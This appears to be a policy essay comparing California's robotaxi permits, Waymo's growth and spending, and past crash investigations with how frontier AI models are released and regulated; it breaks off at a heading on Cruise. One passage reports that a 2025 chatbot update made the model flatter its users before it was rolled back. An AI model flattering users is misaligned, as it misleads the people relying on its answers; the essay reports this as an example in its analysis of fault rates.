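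The DMV rewrote its rules five months after approving Waymo's expansion, so the next applicant will face a more detailed version of this test. A newcomer must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for an ordinary car, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

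California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that already has a permit to drive 25,000 test miles across any area it wants to add. The company must also update its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough for those roads, and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved area.

Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every traffic death, so 25,000 miles are far too few to estimate how often a car will kill someone, though they may well be enough to show that it can't handle a particular city's trams or roundabouts. To judge the risk of rare accidents, the DMV has to rely on the safety case and the company's record elsewhere.

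A permit holder has to apply again before it adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, raises the cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, changes their operating hours, or drops a restriction such as not driving in fog. A new version of the driving software requires another application only if it brings one of those changes, so Waymo can otherwise update every car it runs in California without applying again. A new frontier AI model is more like a new version of the driving software than like a new city.

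Waymo submitted its request to the CPUC on 28 January 2026. The commission's staff check whether the company's passenger safety plan covers everything the commission requires, but they do not re-examine the driving. The plan explains how Waymo will deal with hostile people near the car, help blind or disabled riders find the right vehicle, answer calls during a ride and handle complaints.

Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support, and two bodies protested. One, the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, feared that stalled Waymos would block its buses and trolleys, as it said had happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether robotaxis could operate there. Staff rejected both protests because the commission had already settled the policy and because the DMV is responsible for road safety. They did, however, ask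 Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions and keeps children from riding alone. Waymo answered within two weeks, and the approval came three months later.

The commission has now approved four such requests from Waymo:

| Area | Waymo's request | CPUC approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
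| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Local governments have opposed several of these requests without stopping any. In 2024 the protesters included the city of South San Francisco, San Mateo County and the Los Angeles transport department, according to CPUC (2024). San Francisco challenged the 2023 approval in court and lost, as Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains. Waymo expands city by city, but its permission comes from the state. The DMV requires a company to notify cities of its plans but not to get their consent.

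### How small the steps are

California approves robotaxi expansion in large steps. In 2023, SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, complained that the state had let Waymo begin commercial service with no limits on its hours, its fleet size or where in the city it could operate. The 2026 approval covers a far bigger territory.

Waymo decides how fast to expand within that territory. Maxwell reported that the company would expand gradually, starting with San Diego and continuing to test in Sacramento. Waymo had also just taken its cars off freeways for six weeks, a pause it called voluntary, after videos showed them driving badly in construction zones.

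Waymo's launches in September 2026 offer a rough test of how much the permits contributed to this caution. San Diego needed approval from both California agencies. Tampa needed much less, since Florida lets companies run driverless cars without a comparable permit and bars cities from adding their own rules. Yet Waymo opened both cities on the same schedule. If the permits had made Waymo expand in small steps, it would probably have moved faster in Tampa. But this is only one pair of cities, and Waymo may have kept habits in Florida that it formed under California's rules.

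California clearly adds the power to take permission back. The DMV can shrink a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a human in each car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, usually after 30 days' notice. If the cars pose an imminent hazard, or the company has misrepresented their safety, the DMV can act immediately, as it did with Cruise in 2023. The company may ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime.

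The CPUC's power to delay a request is much weaker. Putting a request on hold does not affect a company's existing service, as the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* shows. Waymo therefore kept charging fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles throughout the 198 days. The delay slowed its growth but did not reduce its existing income.

### States and cities outside California

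Other states require less. Arizona applied its existing rules for ride-hailing companies, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorization, but a company gets it largely by submitting its own statements that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely when something fails.

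The District of Columbia considered much stricter rules than California's. In November 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, published a revised bill that would limit each company to 200 robotaxis and the whole city to 800. Waymo's national fleet is about 20 times the limit for one company. An applicant would first have to test in the District for at least 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles. City officials could order a company to stop at once if its cars became an imminent threat.

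The original draft would have let officials raise the limit once they had approved a company's expansion plan. The revision would require a new law to raise it, as Rogers explains in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (2026). Rogers thought paid rides were unlikely before 2028 even if the council passed the bill quickly, and the bill has since stalled. Of these governments, DC came closest to having officials expand deployment in small steps, but its bill set only one step and had no schedule for moving from 200 cars to 500 if the first 200 did well.

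It also gave officials a deadline to decide on each application, and if they missed it, the company would automatically get its permit. In California, the company cannot deploy its cars if the agencies do nothing. It is useful to ask what happens under any approval system when the agency does not act, because overworked agencies often don't.

### Tesla, Zoox and the federal government

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves an ordinary car before it goes on sale. European regulators check vehicles before sale. Self-certification works fairly well for familiar designs, but it is harder to apply to a car with no steering wheel because the standards assume a driver.

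Zoox, whose vehicles lack a steering wheel and pedals, asked for an exemption. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced that it would let the company deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years, according to Reason. Until then, Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco under a narrower exemption for demonstrations. The federal decision doesn't replace California's permits. In late February 2026, the CPUC's list of requests to charge for driverless rides included only those from Cruise and Waymo.

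Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel, already complied with every applicable standard, and on 3 September 2026 it put a small number into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the process and data behind that certification. Among other things, the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

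An inquiry like this does not by itself take cars off the road. Zoox's exemption limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year, a limit Tesla does not face because it decided that it needed no exemption. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reasoning, other companies will have little reason to apply for exemptions. They may soon have less need to anyway, because the agency plans to drop requirements that only make sense for human drivers, such as manual brake pedals and windscreen wipers.

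Congress could also remove much of the states' role. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

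A broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, did much better, with a committee voting 48 to 1 in its favour, according to Congress Docket. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as part of the House's work on renewing the highway programme. In July, though, the House postponed its vote on the highway bill until after the August recess, as Ogozalek reported in *Graves* (2026). California was still using its own powers in August, and the District was still drafting rules in November.

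San Francisco failed to stop Waymo through the state and has started asking Congress for help. In July 2026 its mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a federal bill on how robotaxis deal with emergency crews, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Lurie had previously promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city.

### What an AI developer has to file

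An AI company in California can release a new frontier model without the state's approval. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, but no official has to read the report first.

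New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An American developer therefore has to publish documents before a release but doesn't need anyone's approval.

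The EU requires more information from developers but doesn't require them to get a permit before releasing a model. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The developer must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine one that refuses. This power resembles the DMV's power to revoke a robotaxi permit.

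The Act comes closer to requiring permission for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A company must complete an assessment before selling such a system, but can usually do this itself, much as Tesla did with the Cybercab. A recent amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

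China is the exception, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could influence public opinion, which covers practically every general chatbot. In practice, companies wait for officials to accept the filing before they launch. The review focuses on the model's output, especially about politics. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and Stix and Pistillo expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside companies.

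China's system shows that governments can require permits for AI models. American lawmakers have chosen to require permission for robotaxis but not for chatbots, and they could change that.

### What the three American proposals would add

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

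The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has changed a good deal since it began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. That draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The frameworks would have covered risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and safety groups objected strongly to that provision.

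A separate bill followed in July, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The current version would leave stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model it thought dangerous, but would have to make its case without a fixed standard.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would make a company wait for approval before releasing an advanced model, as Waymo had to before deploying its robotaxis.

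The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That would help with internal use of models, which a permit for public release would not cover. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then today's frontier models will probably be several generations old.

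Requiring approval for a model differs more than it may seem from having the power to block one. A regulator that can only block a model must notice the danger, gather evidence and act before the release, or at least before much harm is done. Under an approval system, the company must supply the evidence, and it loses money each week until it convinces the regulator. But a slow regulator can delay a harmless, useful model as long as a dangerous one. Frazier and Thierer would presumably cite the 198 days as further evidence against permits.

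### A staged release without a permit

AI companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

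Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards redirected some requests to a weaker model.

This was a staged release, in which a company first gives a model to a few users, or restricts some of its abilities, and widens access later. It closely resembles Waymo's gradual opening of San Diego. Anthropic's version was better designed in one respect, because it chose the first users for their ability to reduce the danger, while early riders in San Diego make later rides safer only by adding test miles.

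Anthropic itself judged that Mythos Preview was dangerous, set the safety condition for a wider release, and judged that it had met that condition. Nobody else could have refused the release. If Anthropic had offered the model to everyone in April, American officials would have had no permit to revoke. Waymo also sets its own pace, but only within the area where the DMV allows it to operate, and the DMV can withdraw that permission.

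A permit would also have applied to Anthropic's rivals. Under the present rules, a competitor with an equally capable model was free to sell it to anyone while Anthropic held back. In Gan's model, most of the danger remains when only one lab slows down. A company that expects to lose customers to rivals by waiting may hold back once or twice, for a couple of months at a time. It is less likely to wait when the gain from going first is large, which is when waiting would matter most.

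### Data centres and local permission

AI companies do, however, need local permission for their data centres, which require land, water and a great deal of electricity. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre planned for the desert outside the city. Residents had objected mainly to its use of water and power.

The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, so the vote did not settle whether it would be built. In July 2026 Miranda Willson of E&E News reported that dozens of data centres were skipping permits that take a long time to get.

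Even if a council's refusal of a data centre held, it would do little to check a model's safety. The council considers how the building will affect the neighbourhood, whether the computers inside will run a frontier model or store photographs. A company that loses one site can train its model at another and still sell it to the people who turned the building down. Once a building has its permit, the company can run any model there for decades without asking again. Similarly, a city that refused Waymo a charging depot would make the service less convenient but learn nothing about how the cars drive.

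Enough refusals could make computing power scarcer and slow the whole industry. Slowing the industry wouldn't always make it safer, because firms with less computing power may also reduce their precautions, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

### Whether permitted steps contain mistakes

Requiring permission for each step contains mistakes only if the company has to wait for that permission, the step is small enough that a mistake harms few people, and somebody can reverse it. Robotaxis in California meet all three conditions, but the steps are small mainly because Waymo chooses to go slowly and has to buy every car. In Texas, even the waiting is close to a formality. The permit records therefore support a narrower lesson than the one people usually draw. Officials who can withdraw permission can stop a mistake from continuing, whether or not they made the steps small.

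That narrower lesson could apply to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can restrict or withdraw the model within hours, and a regulator with the right powers could order the developer to do so. The EU now has such powers, and all three American proposals would create similar ones. Each step would have to add users or abilities instead of territory, but Project Glasswing suggests that this is practical.

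The lesson does not carry over to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run. Once published, the parameters cannot be withdrawn, so any official check has to happen before publication, and it has to be right. A permit that applies only to public release also does not cover internal use. If the most serious mistakes happen inside the company, a regulator modelled on the DMV would inspect the model too late to prevent them.

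## Fleet, user and spending records: how fast each product spreads and what the winner gains

Even in Texas, where permission is close to a formality, a robotaxi company can grow only as fast as it puts cars on the street. AI products spread much faster, but their makers also spend far more than robotaxi companies do, contrary to the common assumption that AI companies grow faster because software needs little capital.

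### Two growth records

Google's self-driving project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By December 2024 it was giving more than 150,000 rides a week, according to Fortune (2024). The forecasting site FutureSearch has collected Waymo's later announced figures.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Its user counts for 2023 and October 2025 come from Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). The mid-2025 count comes from UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and the latest count comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

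| Date | Waymo rides per week | ChatGPT users per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 100 million |
| December 2024 | over 150,000 | |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | |
| Mid-2025 | | over 700 million |
| October 2025 | | over 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | |
| September 2026 | | 1.2 billion |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | |

Rides and users are different units, since one person may take several rides a week. OpenAI also describes the 1.2 billion as its "collective" users, so the figure may include people who use its other products.

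Waymo and OpenAI have recently grown at about the same percentage rate. Waymo gave 50 percent more rides in California in September 2026 than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and OpenAI's user count also rose by about 50 percent over roughly the same year. But OpenAI has reached far more people, and sooner. It passed a billion weekly users in less than four years, while Waymo gives about half a million rides a week six years after opening in Phoenix.

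The gap has little to do with how well each company is run, since Alphabet owns both Waymo and the Gemini chatbot. The Gemini app had reached 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A weekly count would be lower, but Waymo has far fewer users by any count.

In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted that the company would provide more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). In mid-November, Waymo was still saying "more than half a million", according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). That figure is only a minimum, so the actual number may have grown since March.

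A shortage of cars doesn't seem to explain the slow progress. Waymo had just over 2,500 driverless cars at the start of 2026 (Molla, *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*) and between 4,000 and 4,500 by October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). The fleet grew by at least half while the announced number of rides rose by about a quarter.

In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard says this may be because Waymo bought cars faster than demand grew, sent them to prepare new territory, or spread them less efficiently while it paused freeway driving in the summer.

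### Who spends more, and on what

Alphabet funds both robotaxis and frontier AI, so its accounts allow a comparison. Its Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In the same quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, mostly servers, networking equipment and data centres for AI. It has also committed to $1.08 trillion of future spending, not all of it for AI and some of it after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

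Waymo's planned fleet is cheap by comparison. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* reports that Morgan Stanley estimates the new van, the Ojai, costs about $125,000, against about $200,000 for the Jaguar it replaces. At $125,000 each, the extra 16,000 cars would cost $2 billion, less than four days of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter.

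Even $125,000 may be too high. The Next Web also reports that the van costs around $38,000 before Waymo equips it, and that the driving hardware should cost less than $20,000, for a total below $60,000. But Molla, using earlier Morgan Stanley estimates, puts the driverless equipment at about $85,000. Waymo hasn't published a figure that would show which estimate is right.

Robotaxis and frontier AI both need a lot of capital, but a robotaxi company has to buy more cars for each group of new customers. Waymo provides half a million rides a week with 4,000 cars, or 125 rides per car. At that rate, if a million new customers each took one ride a week, Waymo would need 8,000 more cars, which would cost $1 billion by Morgan Stanley's estimate.

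It would also need places to charge and clean those cars, and people to help them when they get stuck. Waymo's remote staff in California assisted cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 1,760 times a day. Hubbard found that the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from one quarter to the next, even though mileage rose 18 percent. At that rate, a fleet that drives five times as far would need about five times as much help.

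AI companies also pay more as they grow. OpenAI's weekly users increased by an average of more than a million a day in the year to September 2026, and the computing they used was a large expense. Some of the data centres that Alphabet is building will answer users' questions, while others will train new models.

A computer in Arizona can answer questions from London and Lagos, but a car in Phoenix can't pick up passengers in either city. The same computer can also switch to a new model, so a developer can give that model to all its existing users within hours, without sending people or equipment to where they live. Waymo can update its whole fleet's software almost as quickly, but the fleet has only a few thousand cars.

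### A fault that appears once in a million uses

The number of people affected matters most when a product has a rare fault that testing missed. If the fault appeared once in every million uses, Waymo would have one case every two weeks at 500,000 rides a week. A chatbot that 1.2 billion people each used once a week would have 1,200 cases a week.

One use per person is a very low assumption. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU. If each message counts as a use, even then the fault would have appeared about 17,500 times a week.

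More users also help a company find the fault sooner. Suppose that the company recognizes a pattern after ten cases and needs another two weeks to fix it:

| Deployment | Uses per week | Time until the tenth case | Cases before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 500,000 | 20 weeks | 11 |
| Chatbot, 1 percent of users | 12 million | 6 days | 34 |
| Chatbot, all users | 1.2 billion | 84 minutes | 2,410 |

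The chatbot company that releases to everyone finds the fault within hours, but 2,400 of the 2,410 cases happen while it works on the fix. Releasing to 1 percent of users first avoids nearly all of the cases and delays the discovery by less than a week. The company also avoids most of the harm if it can switch back to the old model immediately. OpenAI switched back within days in 2025, after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users.

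The calculation assumes that the company hears about every case. A passenger or a camera usually notices when a car hits something, but a person who receives bad advice may never find out. If users report only one case in a hundred, the company needs 1,000 cases to get ten reports. A chatbot released to all its users would reach that number in about six days, but one released to 1 percent of them would take more than a year and a half. A small first release can therefore expose obvious faults, but the developer has to look for hidden ones by testing the model or examining samples of its conversations.

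The example also treats every case as equally bad and assumes that cases are independent. A bad ride can kill someone, while most bad answers are merely annoying. Faults in shared software can also appear in many cars at once, as the simultaneous stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan and Waymo's recalls of thousands of cars suggest.

Waymo has more time to learn between steps partly because it enters each new place slowly. It planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers before launching in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Claims Journal reported that Waymo can go from mapping to paid rides in a few months in some cities but takes much longer in others, especially where there are no rules for robotaxis yet. An AI developer that wants a similar period of learning has to create one deliberately, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

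### How much of a robotaxi lead travels

Fleet records suggest that much of the advantage a robotaxi company gains by being first in a city stays in that city. That would give companies less reason to cut safety than if being first in Phoenix won them the whole world. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in September 2026: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but about 100 in Dallas and only dozens in Denver and San Antonio.

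Riders care mainly about how soon a car arrives. A rival that brought 200 cars to Denver could offer shorter waits there than Waymo, no matter how many cars Waymo had in San Francisco. If Tesla's approach works, those cars could also be cheap. Morgan Stanley expects a Cybercab to cost $25,000, a fifth of its estimate for Waymo's Ojai.

Waymo doesn't even rely on its own app everywhere. In Austin and Atlanta it offers rides through Uber, which already had the customers.

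Some advantages do carry over from one city to another, though. Waymo's cars had driven 173 million miles without a driver by February 2026, according to Semafor, and the software trained on those miles goes into every new car. After 17 years of work, Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February. By October it served 15. *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes the plant near Phoenix where Waymo fits its equipment to cars for the whole country.

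A bad reputation or faulty software can also spread from one market to others. Popa reported that when California banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, the company stopped freeway rides in every other market.

Waymo's experience in London suggests that having the biggest fleet in America does not let it skip the local work abroad. In February Semafor reported that Waymo could start carrying passengers there as soon as September, though the city's streets are very different from California's grids. In October the service was still only a plan, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026).

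### Borders made by governments

Waymo's closest counterpart abroad is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo was providing that April. Each company became large in its own country without having to beat the other.

Governments have also kept Waymo and Apollo Go apart, so their separation doesn't prove that robotaxi markets are naturally local. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule barring the sale of connected cars with Chinese automated-driving software, starting with the 2027 model year. Apollo Go would have trouble entering the American market under that rule even if its cars were cheaper and safer than Waymo's.

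American policy also affects Waymo, because Zeekr, a brand owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the Ojai's body in Ningbo. Waymo adds its own driving system in Arizona. The cars face a 100 percent tariff, but The Next Web reports that it applies only to the stripped-down vehicle's value, roughly $10,000 to $20,000. A US senator has questioned the arrangement. If Congress or the Commerce Department ended it, Waymo would have to find another manufacturer before it could reach 20,000 cars.

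Europe and the Middle East will be better tests, since both American and Chinese companies want to operate there. Baidu agreed with Uber in 2025 to put thousands of cars on Uber's app outside the United States and mainland China, and it has announced plans with Lyft, another ride-hailing company, for Germany and Britain. If Waymo's American experience gives it a decisive advantage, it should beat Baidu in cities that are new to both. If they share those cities, or each wins some, that would support the view that robotaxi markets are local.

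National borders also limit access to frontier AI. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where the government reviews chatbots before launch. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which itself employed foreign nationals, responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to Jon Keegan of Sherwood News.

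American officials had no release permit to revoke, but they stopped a product within days of its launch by restricting who could use the models. The public already had access to one of the models when the order arrived. A government can therefore block a model in its own country or in every other country, but unless one does, a developer can enter most countries at once.

### What investors expect the winner to gain

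Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026. At the latest quarter's rate, that is about 85 times the yearly revenue of all of Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo. Investors who bought at that price must expect Waymo's sales to grow enormously.

But outside investors supplied only a small part of the money. The Next Web reports that Alphabet provided about $13 billion of the $16 billion Waymo raised. In October Waymo borrowed another $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone. Lenders don't share in the profits if a company takes over the market, so the loan is weak evidence of how much they think the winner will gain. It mainly suggests they expect Waymo to repay them.

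A high valuation also can't show whether Alphabet expects the first company to take nearly the whole market or expects robotaxis to be a good business for four or five companies. Alphabet's spending of $51.4 billion in one quarter, mostly on AI, is similarly ambiguous. The company could be trying to finish ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, or just paying to serve a billion users.

### Whether an AI lead grows by itself

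A company whose AI speeds up its own research has an advantage that Waymo lacks, because cars don't design their successors. A robotaxi lead also reinforces itself to some extent, since more rides produce more driving data, but the cars can collect that data only as fast as they drive.

Suppose one AI company is six months of research ahead of another. The leader's better model speeds up its research by 50 percent, while the rival's older model provides a 20 percent speedup. In a year, the leader does work that would have taken 18 months without the model, and the rival does 14.4 months' worth, so the lead grows from 6 months of work to 9.6. If this continues, a small lead now will become a large advantage later.

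If the rival's model is just as helpful, both companies do 18 months of work in the year. The lead is still six months of work, but at the new speed the rival needs only four months to cover it. So the lead grows only if the leader's research speeds up more than its rival's.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up research comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. In October it disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

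These are big changes, but the figures don't measure the speed of research. Anthropic based the 26 percent on ratings from its own models. Writing 45 times as much code doesn't produce 45 times as many discoveries, particularly if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The figures also describe only one company, which matters more for judging what the winner gains. AI also writes most of the code at other leading developers, so Anthropic may have gained little advantage over them.

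In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, are only some months behind. This gives some reason to doubt that AI-assisted research has already given any company a runaway lead, since we would then expect the others to be falling further behind.

Rivals might be falling behind without outsiders noticing. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. If they use these internally first, as Stix and Pistillo expect, one company could widen its lead while its public products still looked ordinary. To find out, outsiders would need to compare how much AI speeds up research at several companies at the same time, and they can't do that with the figures companies now publish.

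A growing lead is so far a serious possibility for frontier AI, not an established fact, but executives may act on it anyway. In the shortcut example, a company might see a one in four chance that first place is worth 40 and expect it to be worth 4 otherwise. First place would then be worth 13 on average, enough to justify a shortcut with an expected loss of 10, even if the company bears the whole loss and most likely gains only 4.

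### Models that nobody can take back

Open-weight models are one reason a lead may not last, and they also reduce what the leader gains from it. A company that has fallen behind can study such a model and train it further instead of starting from nothing. Customers can switch to an open-weight model if the leader raises prices.

But if nobody can withdraw a release, its mistakes are also permanent, even if the developer later publishes a corrected version. If people keep using the old version 10 million times a week, a fault that appears once in a million uses will occur 520 times a year.

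People who want to misuse a model also have a reason to keep the faulty version, especially if the fault is a missing safeguard. Releasing the parameters to a few users first helps only if none of them passes on a copy. The developer can still test the model on its own computers before publishing it, and so find some faults while it can still withdraw the model.

Robotaxis have no close equivalent. Waymo can take every car it owns off the road, as it did on freeways in November. Even if it published its driving software, anyone who wanted to run a robotaxi service would still need to buy cars, fit them with suitable sensors and, in most places, get permission to operate them.

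## Robotaxi accident investigations and what each company paid

A robotaxi company can pull its cars off the road within hours, so its losses from an accident depend largely on how many cars stop driving and for how long. Uber, Cruise, Baidu and Waymo have each had to stop some or all of their cars. An Uber car killed a woman, and a Cruise car badly injured another. The Baidu stoppage and most of Waymo's problems involved no injuries, yet they led to some of the broadest restrictions.

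### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software dropped her earlier positions from its calculations, so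 it never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response because it feared false alarms. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm, slow down gently, and leave the employee to take over. In Tempe, the alarm came about 0.2 seconds before impact. Under this design, the car would not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable, even when doing so could mean an injury instead of a death.

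Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking system whenever the car drove itself, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car had no way to resolve conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though Volvo had an interest in that result and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber's engineers also found a fix quickly. In their simulation, the software they had by September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

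The employee could also have prevented the crash. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers 66 feet a second. A driver who took a second and a half to react would have traveled about 100 feet, and hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 100, so 350 feet was more than enough to stop. But the employee was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds.

The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for letting it happen. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing in-car video caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, though they rarely reviewed it unless somebody had reported a problem. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division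 and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB also faulted Arizona, which had not reviewed the safety of Uber's plans before letting it test.

Uber stopped road testing in every city the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It settled with the woman's family for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

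Toyota, Denso and SoftBank still agreed in April 2019 to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020, after the pandemic had badly hurt its ride business, Uber exchanged the unit for shares in Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

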